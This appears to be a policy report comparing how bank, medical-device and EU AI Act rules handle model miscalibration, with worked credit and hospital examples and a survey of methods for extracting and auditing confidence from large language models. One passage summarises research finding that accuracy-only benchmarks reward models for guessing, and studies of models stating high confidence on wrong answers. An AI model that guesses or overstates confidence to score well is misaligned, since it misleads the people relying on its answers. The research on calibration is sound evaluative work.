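The bank's board should set its own thresholds for acceptable performance and its own tolerance for errors before a model fails. The bank's policies should also state in advance how staff will look for the cause of a breach and which criteria determine whether to recalibrate or redevelop the model. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole system.

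The Prudential Regulation Authority regards all model outputs as inherently uncertain. A bank should be able to show that it understands, monitors and manages this uncertainty, including uncertainty in the model's estimated parameters, but SS1/23 does not prescribe an interval around each output. For models that recalibrate themselves, the bank should test material changes that build up over time by comparing the model's earlier and later outputs with actual outcomes.

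These are supervisory expectations, not legislation. The Prudential Regulation Authority clarified in *LIAF01/26*, a set of minor amendments from April 2026, that the expectations are not conditions for approving a bank's capital models. A firm that receives its first approval has 12 months to meet them.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) released a new version of its model-risk guidance, *Guideline E-23*, on 11 September 2025, according to *Model Risk Governance for Financial Institutions*, a summary by the law firm McMillan. The new version takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. The 2017 version covered only institutions that take deposits.

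Under E-23, each model receives a risk rating that determines how often and how thoroughly the institution reviews and monitors it. Institutions have reason to reconsider the rating if the model's performance falls or its data or use changes materially. OSFI accepts that some uncertainty remains after every check, and suggests institutions could respond with capital reserves, more cautious models or contingency plans.

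In its replies to comments on the draft, OSFI declined to set a fixed review frequency, although firms with hundreds of models had asked for clarity. It expects firms to approve model changes internally before implementing them. A firm must set its own criteria for when a continuously learning model has materially changed. OSFI also refused firms' request for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after installing them, but a firm may allow limited use of an unvalidated model under an exceptions policy.

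| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Withdrawn | In effect | In effect | Begins 1 May 2027 |
| Frequency of review | At least yearly | Bank decides | Depends on the model's risk tier | Depends on the model's risk rating |
| Recalibration | Warranted if outcomes consistently miss the bank's thresholds | May be warranted | Bank sets criteria in advance | Internal approval before a model change |
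| Uncertainty | Suggests ranges and confidence intervals | Encourages users to communicate limitations | Bank must show that it understands and manages it | Suggests reserves, caution or contingency plans |

### One credit model, from breach to revalidation

Suppose, for example, that a bank uses a model to approve personal loans and refuses anyone with a predicted default probability above 8%. After years of lending only through branches, it launches an app. In the following months, it makes 16,000 loans through branches and 4,000 through the app. The model predicts an average default probability of 3% for each group.

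Six months later, borrowers are missing payments 20% more often than past borrowers with the same scores, which exceeds the bank's early-warning limit of 10%. Branch borrowers are behaving as before, but app borrowers miss payments twice as often. A recession is an unlikely explanation because both groups face the same economy. The model is now scoring a new kind of client, which is one of the changes that both US texts tell banks to watch for.

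Too few loans have defaulted so far for the bank to recalibrate reliably, so it applies an overlay that doubles the default probability of every new app applicant. An applicant with a stated risk of 5% is now treated as having a risk of 10% and does not get a loan. Under the British principles, the bank should explain its reasons for the overlay, have it independently reviewed and show decision makers the results with and without it. It should also decide in advance when to reduce or remove the overlay, and when prolonged use will trigger a new validation. If the bank considered the overlay too crude, it could restrict the model to branch applicants.

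**The recalibration.** After a year, 780 of the original 20,000 borrowers have defaulted instead of the expected 600.

| | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Forecast after one correction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 480 | 492 | 624 |
| App | 120 | 288 | 156 |
| Total | 600 | 780 | 780 |

A single correction for all borrowers would make predicted defaults match the total, but it would make the model worse for branch customers and still predict barely half of the defaults among app customers. The bank therefore recalculates the intercept for app applicants only. This multiplies their predicted odds of default by about 2.5, so a predicted probability of 3% becomes 7.2%.

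The bank must remove the overlay at the same time. Otherwise, the software would double the corrected figure to 14.4%, and the bank would refuse applicants whose real risk was below its limit. This mistake is easy to make when different teams maintain the model and the overlays, so the bank's model inventory needs to include both.

The bank used 3,000 of the app loans to calculate the correction and kept the other 1,000 for an independent validator. For those 1,000 loans, the original model predicted 30 defaults, the model with the overlay 60 and the recalibrated model 72. There were actually 74 defaults, so the recalibrated model was closest. The 2011 guidance called this comparison a parallel outcomes analysis. If the adjusted model had done no better than the original, the bank would probably have needed to make further changes before replacing the original.

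The test is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Even if defaults were independent and the model's 7.2% rate were correct, anywhere from about 56 to 88 of the 1,000 borrowers could default. If the true rate were 8.5%, the number of defaults would still fall in that range about two-thirds of the time. All the borrowers also come from the same year, and the 2011 guidance warned that holding back part of the data is no substitute for back-testing on a later period. A sensible validator would approve the model on condition that the bank monitors early payments closely and repeats the comparison a year later.

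The new cut-off limits what the bank can learn from that comparison. After recalibration, the bank refuses app applicants whose risk was above about 3.4% under the old model. It doesn't see whether they would have repaid, so it cannot easily discover that the correction was too severe for them. It could learn more by approving a small random sample of these applicants, but this would lead to some extra defaults.

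If the bank needs a new overlay for app customers every year, changing the intercept is probably not enough. The British principles treat repeated overlays as a possible sign of flawed design. The bank may need to redevelop the model to include information that matters for these customers, such as how recently they opened their accounts.

### Who sees the results

Reports on this model would go to its owner, the validators and senior managers. In Britain, the board should receive regular reports on significant changes in model performance, and the bank must give its self-assessment to its supervisor on request. For models used in financial reporting, the audit committee should receive a report at least once a year, in time for the external auditor to use it. Canada's definition of a model's "stakeholders" covers people involved in building, using and governing the model. The examples in the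 definition include the legal and compliance teams but not customers.

Neither the US guidance nor SS1/23 calls for banks to tell borrowers their default probability or how uncertain it is. Someone who applied through the app and was refused while the overlay was in place would not learn from disclosures under either text that the model had estimated their default risk at 5%, within the bank's limit, and that staff had doubled the estimate.

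## How would each regime respond to the same failure?

The bank in that example found its error within months because it could see which borrowers were missing payments. A hospital or a software company with the same error might take years to find it. Under each set of rules, the response to the same failure depends largely on who holds the outcome data and who must review it.

### The test case

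A model moves to a new site or portfolio with 2,000 cases a year. It predicts an average risk of 10%, or 200 events, but 300 occur, so the O:E ratio is 1.5. The model still ranks cases as well as before, so its AUROC does not change.

Multiplying everyone's odds by about 1.7 would correct the error, raising a stated 12% to about 19%. If staff act at a risk of 15%, they currently overlook people with a stated risk between about 9% and 15%, whose real risk is above the threshold.

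In the table, the event is a medical complication in the first two columns and a default in the last two. The EU columns assume that the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties have begun. In the third column, a bank uses a credit score it bought from another company.

| | Hospital score, US | Hospital score, EU | Credit score, EU AI Act | Default model for bank capital, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the outcomes? | The hospital | The hospital | The bank, but not necessarily the provider | The bank |
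| Must anyone compare them with the predictions? | Generally no, unless FDA has imposed a condition on the device | The maker must monitor performance but chooses the measure | The provider must monitor accuracy but chooses the measure | The bank must, for each grade of borrower |
| What is the trigger? | A reportable injury or malfunction, a complaint, or a limit in an authorised change plan | A threshold in the maker's plan, or a significant rise in incidents | Reason to think the system no longer complies | Defaults outside the expected range |
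| Does recalibration need permission? | Probably, unless an authorised plan covers it | Often, depending on the device and what the notified body has agreed | Not from an outside body, but an unplanned change may require a new self-assessment | Only if the change is material |
| What are users told? | The new performance, on an updated label | The new performance, in updated instructions | The new accuracy, in updated instructions | Managers and the supervisor receive validation results |
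| What if nobody acts? | Usually nothing until someone reports harm or a malfunction | Authorities can order a correction or withdrawal once they learn of the error | A fine is possible if accuracy is no longer "appropriate" | The supervisor can require more capital or withdraw permission to use the model |

### The hospital score

The American hospital has all 300 complications in its records, but it usually has no duty to count them. If its quality team counts them and tells the maker, the maker has a complaint to investigate under its quality system. Whether the hospital counts them may therefore matter more than any reporting deadline.

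The hospital can also act before FDA clears a new version. If the label lets users choose the alert threshold, the hospital can lower it from 15% to about 9%, which selects the same patients as a corrected model would at 15%. The hospital would have to restore the old threshold the day a recalibrated version arrived, or it would start treating patients whose real risk was as low as 9%.

In the EU, if the maker's surveillance plan set a limit of 1.25 for the O:E ratio, a ratio of 1.5 would breach it, but a plan that only counts complaints would probably miss the error. The hospital will have its own duties as a deployer under the AI Act, and one looks relevant here. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that a deployer must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. But this failure could occur even if the hospital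 recorded every age and blood test perfectly, because the error lies in how often the complication follows.

Requiring deployers to stop using a system that may endanger people's health is a blunt remedy when the model still ranks patients well, because doctors might miss more high-risk patients without the score than with it. A provider could reduce this problem by explaining in the instructions when a hospital should change the threshold and when it should switch the system off.

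In Germany, a hospital that wants to record how staff respond to alerts may have to involve its works council, which represents the staff. *RISED* (2026) notes that works councils have a say over algorithmic monitoring tools, and therefore expects that some hospitals will need their agreement before deploying clinical AI.

An injured patient could sue, but this kind of error is hard to prove in court. The EU's new product liability directive expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) points out that claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, although the directive lets courts presume some of this in difficult technical cases. For example, a patient with a stated risk of 12% might go untreated and have the complication. Even if the patient can show that the score was wrong,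 a treatment that halves the risk would have had only an even chance of preventing the complication.

### The credit score

A bank that buys a credit score sees every default among its own borrowers, while the provider may see none. The AI Act lets the bank meet its own monitoring duty by following financial governance rules, which leaves much of the checking to banking supervisors.

According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a 2024 law-firm guide, deployers of credit-scoring systems, such as the bank, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and update the assessment if circumstances change. The assessment covers who will be affected, so lending to a new group of borrowers should prompt an update. The bank could then check whether the model suits those borrowers, but the assessment concerns their rights and doesn't require a calibration test.

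The direction of the error also matters. In the test case the model understates risk, so the bank approves loans it would otherwise refuse and loses money on some of them. Some borrowers end up with debts they can't repay, but few applicants will complain about being accepted. If the model instead predicted 15% and only 10% defaulted, the bank would refuse creditworthy people, a harm that falls more clearly within the Act's concern for fundamental rights. Capital rules are more concerned with understated risk.

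Applicants learn little in either case. Article 26 requires the bank to tell them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, but not to disclose their default probability or that the probabilities have turned out to be wrong.

### The default model

If a bank wants to use an approved capital model on additional portfolios or entities, the ECB treats this as an extension and must approve it first if it is material. But a device maker can sell the same score to another hospital without asking anyone, as long as the intended purpose stays the same.

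The ECB's guide, updated in June (ECB, 2026), covers a nearly identical situation. When a bank takes over another bank's loans and extends its model to them, the ECB expects it to calibrate the model on the default histories of both. That alone could repeat the mistake of correcting branch and app borrowers together. If 8,000 existing borrowers default at a rate of 10% and 2,000 acquired borrowers at 15%, the combined rate of 11% fits neither group.

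To guard against this, the guide says models should work adequately in each significant part of a portfolio, such as a region or a type of client. It also treats a clearly different default rate in a material subset of a grade as a sign that the grade mixes unlike borrowers. If the bank can't obtain the acquired loans' history and can't show that the gap causes no bias, it should adjust its estimates and add a margin of conservatism. A hospital that installs a risk score without local history usually sees the same percentages as other hospitals, with no margin added for the missing evidence.

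Once the model is in use, the Capital Requirements Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2013) requires the bank to compare actual defaults with its estimates for each grade. The bank must analyse the reasons for any result outside the expected range and update the comparison and analysis at least once a year. The duty also covers purchased models. In its guide, the ECB expects a bank to calculate long-run default rates from its own data even if a vendor built the model, and holds the bank responsible for how the model performs.

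But a first year with 300 defaults may not lead to recalibration. For personal loans with a 10% probability of default, the EU capital formula assumes a correlation between borrowers of about 0.03. With that correlation, the default rate would reach 15% or more in about 8% of years even if the model were correct. The long-run average that *Article 180 Requirements specific to PD estimation* requires also moves slowly. After ten years that averaged 10%, one year at 15% raises it to only about 10.5%. The bank has to explain the excess straight away but has to raise its estimates only if defaults stay above them.

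The penalty, a higher capital requirement, is also proportionally smaller than the error. Suppose the bank has lent €100 million and loses half of each loan that defaults. Raising the estimated probability of default from 10% to 15% increases expected losses by 50%, from €5 million to €7.5 million, but increases the capital requirement by only 17%, from about €6.7 million to €7.9 million. If the bank does not comply with the standards for internal models, the Basel Committee wants supervisors to consider requiring extra capital until it does.

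A US bank that used the same model only to approve loans would set its own schedule and tolerance under the April 2026 guidance.

### Why the regimes differ

Banks are easier to regulate in this respect because they own the model, have the outcome data and bear the losses. Even without a legal duty, a lender has a financial reason to notice 100 extra defaults. A device maker doesn't pay for the extra complications and often can't see them. The hospital can see them but may be unable to change the model and may have no staff to study it.

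Dividing the work between provider and deployer does not by itself solve this problem. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* distinguishes a nominal duty to monitor from effective monitoring. If a provider sells to 50 hospitals and only five report outcomes, it is legally required to monitor all 50 with evidence from five. The other 45 could include hospitals with unusual patients. Contractually requiring every hospital to report outcomes would do more to close this gap than extra documentation from the provider.

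Supervisors also have much more contact with banks than device regulators have with hospitals. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results* set out how banks submit their tests of credit models, and EU law requires supervisors to review permission to use such models at least every three years. FDA looks most closely at a device before it reaches the market. It can inspect the maker later, but its inspectors will not find complications there that only the hospital has recorded.

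Device regulators could not simply copy this arrangement. The ECB directly supervises a little over 100 banking groups, whereas the FDA lists more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices, and a single device may behave differently in each of hundreds of hospitals. A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026) reports that the volume of "material" model changes had strained even bank supervisors' resources, which is one reason the EBA wants fewer changes to need approval.

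Banking also has a common unit, since regulators can convert a higher default probability into euros of capital. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that neither legislators nor the Commission has presented a method for calculating it. The paper also shows that the calculated risk depends on how someone defines the event.

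Suppose the error at the hospital leaves 300 of the 2,000 patients untreated each year. If their real risk of complications is 18% and treatment would halve it, the error causes about 27 avoidable complications a year. Any one patient has about a 1.4% chance of being harmed, but the error is almost certain to harm somebody during the year. A provider could therefore call the risk low by using the probability for one patient, while an authority could call it unacceptable by using the probability for the whole group. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if providers and deployers can choose the calculation method themselves. Some might avoid collecting data, because a provider that records no harms can estimate their probability as zero.

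### Does any framework define acceptable risk?

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major framework specifies acceptable AI risk in measurable terms or gives a technical way to verify it. They contrast AI rules in the EU, China and the United States with those in aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Their claim holds for the AI Act and for the voluntary AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The NIST framework calls for quantitative evidence but, as *RISED* notes, sets no metrics or thresholds.

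Bank capital rules, which Levy and Perl do not examine, are a partial counterexample. The formula for loans is meant to cover losses in all but one year in 1,000. For trading models, the law sets how often losses may exceed the forecast and how much extra capital a bank must hold for each further time they do. Both rules define acceptable risk in measurable terms, and supervisors can check the trading rule against real outcomes within a year.

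The rules for default models are less exact. They specify how much loss a bank's capital must absorb, but not how far a stated default probability may be from the truth. The law refers to an "expected range" and leaves the bank to set standards for when a deviation puts its estimates in doubt. The ECB's guide limits this freedom for banks that calibrate several grades together. It treats errors in the same direction across consecutive grades as systematic, even if each is too small to be statistically significant. In the test case, defaults would probably exceed the estimate in almost every grade, so a bank could not dismiss the errors by assessing each grade separately.

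Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the maximum failure rate and the range of inputs a system must handle. A developer would then test the system on many slightly altered inputs to estimate how often the output changes wrongly. This method would miss the failure in the test case, because the model gives each patient the same stable score as before and only the frequency of complications has changed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their certificate does not cover behaviour outside the certified conditions.

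Their first step would be more useful here than their second. An authority could set a maximum O:E ratio and require a check against local outcomes. The maximum would have to be set separately for each use, because an error of five percentage points matters when doctors treat patients whose predicted risk reaches 15%, but may be harmless when they use the score only to rank patients on a waiting list.

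Without such a decision, the provider has to set the threshold itself. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a file format in which developers record each threshold, its justification and the remaining risk they accept. A provider of a credit or hospital score could enter an upper O:E limit of 1.25 there, and software could flag the 1.5. But the AI Act contains no figure to support that limit, and another provider could enter 1.6, which would leave the 1.5 unflagged.

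## Can a general-purpose model state confidence that a regulator could check?

A regulator can apply an O:E limit, whether 1.25 or 1.6, only if a system outputs probabilities and someone later observes whether the predicted events happened. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, often meets neither condition. If a user asks whether two drugs are safe together, the model's answer is in sentences, without a probability, and its provider never learns what happened to the patient.

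Engineers can obtain a measure of confidence from a general-purpose model. A regulator could check that measure on a fixed task whose answers can be marked right or wrong. For open-ended use, a regulator could check it only on a chosen set of questions, which may not resemble what people ask.

### Four ways to obtain confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers score low on this measure, since ten tokens at 95% each give about 60%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a common correction for length, which would bring this example back to 95%. Neither figure is the probability that the answer is true. The model divides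 its probability among the different ways of phrasing a claim, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so a well-known fact can look doubtful.

A simpler method is to ask the model for a percentage. This works for almost any task, and the user sees the result. But the percentage can change with the wording of the request. If the percentages prove unreliable, the model may contain no useful information about its likely errors, or it may contain that information and express it badly.

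Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved the problem of varied phrasing by comparing meanings instead of words. Their method groups answers that mean the same thing and then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

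H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If seven agree and the other three split two to one, it is 0.80, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the method detected errors better than token-level confidence. But it is designed to catch arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next, so if a model gives the same wrong dose ten times, the entropy is still 0.

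Developers can also train a separate model to predict whether an answer is correct. Machine translation has long used such models to estimate a translation's quality without a reference version. Such a predictor is much like the risk models in hospitals and banks, and it can drift in the same way.

| Method | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to produce that exact wording | The model's internal probabilities, which many providers withhold |
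| Stated percentage | What the model writes when asked how sure it is | Ordinary use |
| Agreement across answers | How often repeated answers share a meaning | Ordinary use, several times per question |
| Separate predictor | How often similar answers were right in the past | Past answers marked right or wrong, and sometimes the model's internal activity |

A regulator could therefore test stated percentages and agreement without the provider's help. It would have to specify the method, because a model can be well calibrated by one measure and poorly calibrated by another.

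### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and used the probability the model gave to each option as its confidence. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, but afterwards they matched much less closely.

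Later studies disagree about whether post-training usually harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a model from the French company Mistral. The version trained on preferences between pairs of answers was significantly miscalibrated, while the original and a version trained only on example answers were better calibrated. It also found that step-by-step reasoning before an answer, which many newer models use, can break calibration. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3 models of various sizes. A regulator would have to test each finished model, because neither result predicts how well calibrated another model will be.

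Poorly calibrated probabilities may still be informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model was very overconfident until the researchers rescaled its probabilities. The rescaled probabilities predicted when the model would decline to answer, and a rise of ten percentage points cut the odds of abstaining by about 42%. When allowed to abstain, the model answered only 18% of the questions and got about 77% of those right.

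Developers seldom publish such checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They call the review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace some false answers to the first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They argue that such errors survive later training because developers select models using tests that reward guessing.

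Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so always guessing gives it a higher score.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects

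p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point and the same model should answer.

An auditor could ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and check whether the model abstains when it should. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that answering beats constant abstention only if accuracy on the attempted questions exceeds the threshold. Suppose a model told to answer only above 90% confidence attempts 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 340 right, for 85% accuracy. Each correct answer earns one point and each error loses nine, so the model finishes 200 points below one that never answers. The auditor should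 also report the abstention rate, because a model could achieve high accuracy by answering only the easiest questions.

In April 2026, the same four authors extended the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, then abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a company that competes on accuracy has a reason not to use the safeguard.

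It may also be hard to train one model to follow every confidence threshold. An earlier attempt failed to teach a consistent strategy across the full range of thresholds, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which proposes a new training method. An auditor should not assume that a model that passes at a 50% threshold will also pass at 90%.

### How newer models perform

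The quality of stated probabilities varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were effectively unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

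The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these results do not isolate calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have been calibrated overall but scored 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 means that its percentages helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The poor scores are more worrying, because any model could have achieved 0.1875 by guessing at random and stating its chance of being right.

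Accuracy on a single try can also hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in a row, they passed 85.8% of sets on average.

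The gap between models was also wider on the stricter measure, where GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 92.4% to 63.0%, compared with 97.8% to 91.2% on single tries. A buyer who saw only the single-try scores might consider the two models almost interchangeable.

These results also show that agreement is a limited measure of confidence. Astra got a few questions wrong nearly every time, and asking again would expose those errors only if the wrong answers differed from one another. Because its errors were concentrated on these questions, Astra completed far more of the sets than the roughly 70% expected if the errors had been scattered at random. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model never answered correctly.

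Passing one question also did little to guarantee that a model would pass its variants. Among the 12 best models, in most sets where a model made any error, it erred on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. The exact success rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed.

Some models expressed doubt in words. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not label hedging in correct answers, so the figures don't show whether a hedge is a useful warning, since a model that hedged every answer would score 100%.

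Abstention varies even more. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to reply "NA". They made up an answer between 0.5% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano did best, slightly ahead of the larger GPT-5.

### Evidence from medicine

Multiple-choice exams again give the most encouraging results. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on US medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at the same level of confidence.

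Stated confidence has performed worse. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* examination asked four systems to rate their confidence. GPT-4o gave at least 8 out of 10 to 165 of its 166 correct answers, but also to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Rejecting every answer rated below 8 would have caught only four of the 71 errors.

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Grok gave its maximum confidence to 69% of its answers.

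The nursing and radiology studies used models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Newer medical evidence is limited partly because few researchers measure calibration. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, found calibration results in only a minority of studies.

### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, even if the model's own probabilities are not calibrated. A standard for the AI Act could adopt this method.

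Suppose a hospital wants a 90% guarantee for multiple-choice questions about diagnosis. It first gives the model 99 calibration questions with known answers. For each one it calculates a score:

score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct answer)

The hospital sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its cut-off, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that score is 0.85, the hospital answers a new question by keeping every option that scores 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives the four options 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two. The sets are larger when the model is uncertain, so a doctor can see when it has not narrowed the answer down.

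The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new case must be like another draw from the same pool as the calibration cases. It is also an average over all cases. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each kind of case is generally impossible with finite data. If 90% of the hospital's cases are routine and 10% are rare diseases, the sets could contain the correct answer for 95% of routine cases but only 45% of rare ones and still reach 90% overall. At a specialist centre where half the cases are rare, the same model and cut-off would reach only 70%.

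Open-ended use violates the condition more thoroughly, because no fixed set of calibration questions represents everything users ask. A provider may calibrate a chatbot on medical exam questions, but its users will also ask about tax returns, computer code and family arguments. The mix of questions also changes with the season, the news and each new product built on the model.

Free text raises a further problem because the method needs a list of possible answers and a way to recognise the correct one. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that some researchers have therefore restricted the method to formats such as multiple choice. Others use a looser definition of correctness, such as logical consistency with a reference answer. An incomplete or misleading answer can meet that definition, so the guarantee applies to the definition and not to the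 truth. Researchers can also sample several answers and keep the plausible ones, but *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that the sample may contain no acceptable answer.

A provider could instead promise that the model will abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong. Users need this promise to limit errors among the answers they receive, which is the guarantee *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* aims to provide. A limit of 5% wrong answers across all questions would allow a model to answer only 10% of them and get half of those wrong.

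### Obstacles to a regulatory test

A calibration test must draw its questions from some population, and no single population is the right one for a general-purpose model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that nearly all their models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics, while much of the worst model's error came from overconfidence on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. A provider that chose its own questions could improve its result by including more mathematics. A regulator could prevent this by writing the questions and keeping them private, as these researchers did, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each subject.

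Long answers often have no agreed standard of correctness. Suppose a model writes a report containing 30 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the whole report has about a 55% chance of being free of errors. A statement that the model is "98% reliable" therefore means little until someone specifies whether it refers to individual claims or whole reports.

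Some errors also can't be detected from the question and answer alone. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. In medical summaries, a missing warning may matter more than a false sentence, and automatic scores that compare wording detect such omissions poorly.

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as correct, the provider would rarely see the outcome. It may have a record of the conversation, but not of whether the user took the medicine, filed the tax return or found the mistake. Complaints can't replace this information, because the users who complain are not a random sample and many users never discover that an answer was wrong.

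The model may also change before anyone finishes checking it. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions, but before they ran the final test, Google retired it and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Sixteen of the 18 models in their November paper came out after they finished collecting questions in late July. A bank that waits a year to observe defaults would often be judging a model that its provider had already replaced.

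A model's test results can depend on its settings as well as its version. On the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded in 63.1% of sets at low reasoning effort and 80.5% at high. A provider could reduce the effort to save money without changing the model's name, so a test result needs to include both the model version and the reasoning effort.

### What changes when the use is fixed

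Most of these obstacles are smaller if the model has one defined task. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read referral letters and state the probability that a specialist will consider the patient urgent. The population is the hospital's own letters, the answer is yes or no, and the specialist supplies it within days. If the model predicts 400 urgent cases among 2,000 letters and the specialists find 520, the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 1.3. The specialists should judge the letters without seeing the model's probabilities, which could influence the judgments used to check the model.

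The hospital could then recalibrate the stated percentages without access to the model's code. Recalibration can work well on a narrow task. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a smaller model to adjust GPT-4o's confidence and cut its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%, without training on correct answers. The ECE of a version of Llama 3.1 fell from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical exam questions.

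But recalibration cannot improve the ranking of patients, so it would help little if the model stated 90% for nearly every letter. The nursing exam results suggest that stated confidence carries this risk. The hospital might do better to estimate confidence from agreement across repeated answers or from a separate predictor trained on its past letters.

Even when the use is fixed, the hospital has the outcomes and the provider does not, so the hospital must either run the check itself or send the results to the provider, as with a sepsis score. Version changes are also still a problem, but the hospital can manage them by contract. It could require notice before any change to the model or its settings, and test the new version on several hundred recent letters before specialists rely on it.

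Correctness is straightforward to define only if the output is simple. If the hospital uses the same model to write discharge summaries, it knows the population but still has to decide what makes a summary correct. It could check individual facts, such as the dose of each drug and the date of the next appointment. That would not catch an allergy the model left out, so the hospital would also need a list of what every summary must contain.

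## Which rules already reach general-purpose AI?

A hospital that recalibrates a language model on its own referral letters still depends on the model's developer, which can replace the model at any time. Few rules govern what the developer owes the hospital. The EU AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, but none mentions calibration. US device and bank regulators have so far published only a nonbinding discussion paper and a nonbinding framework for examiners. The main state laws on advanced models deal with catastrophic risks.

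### What the AI Act asks of model developers

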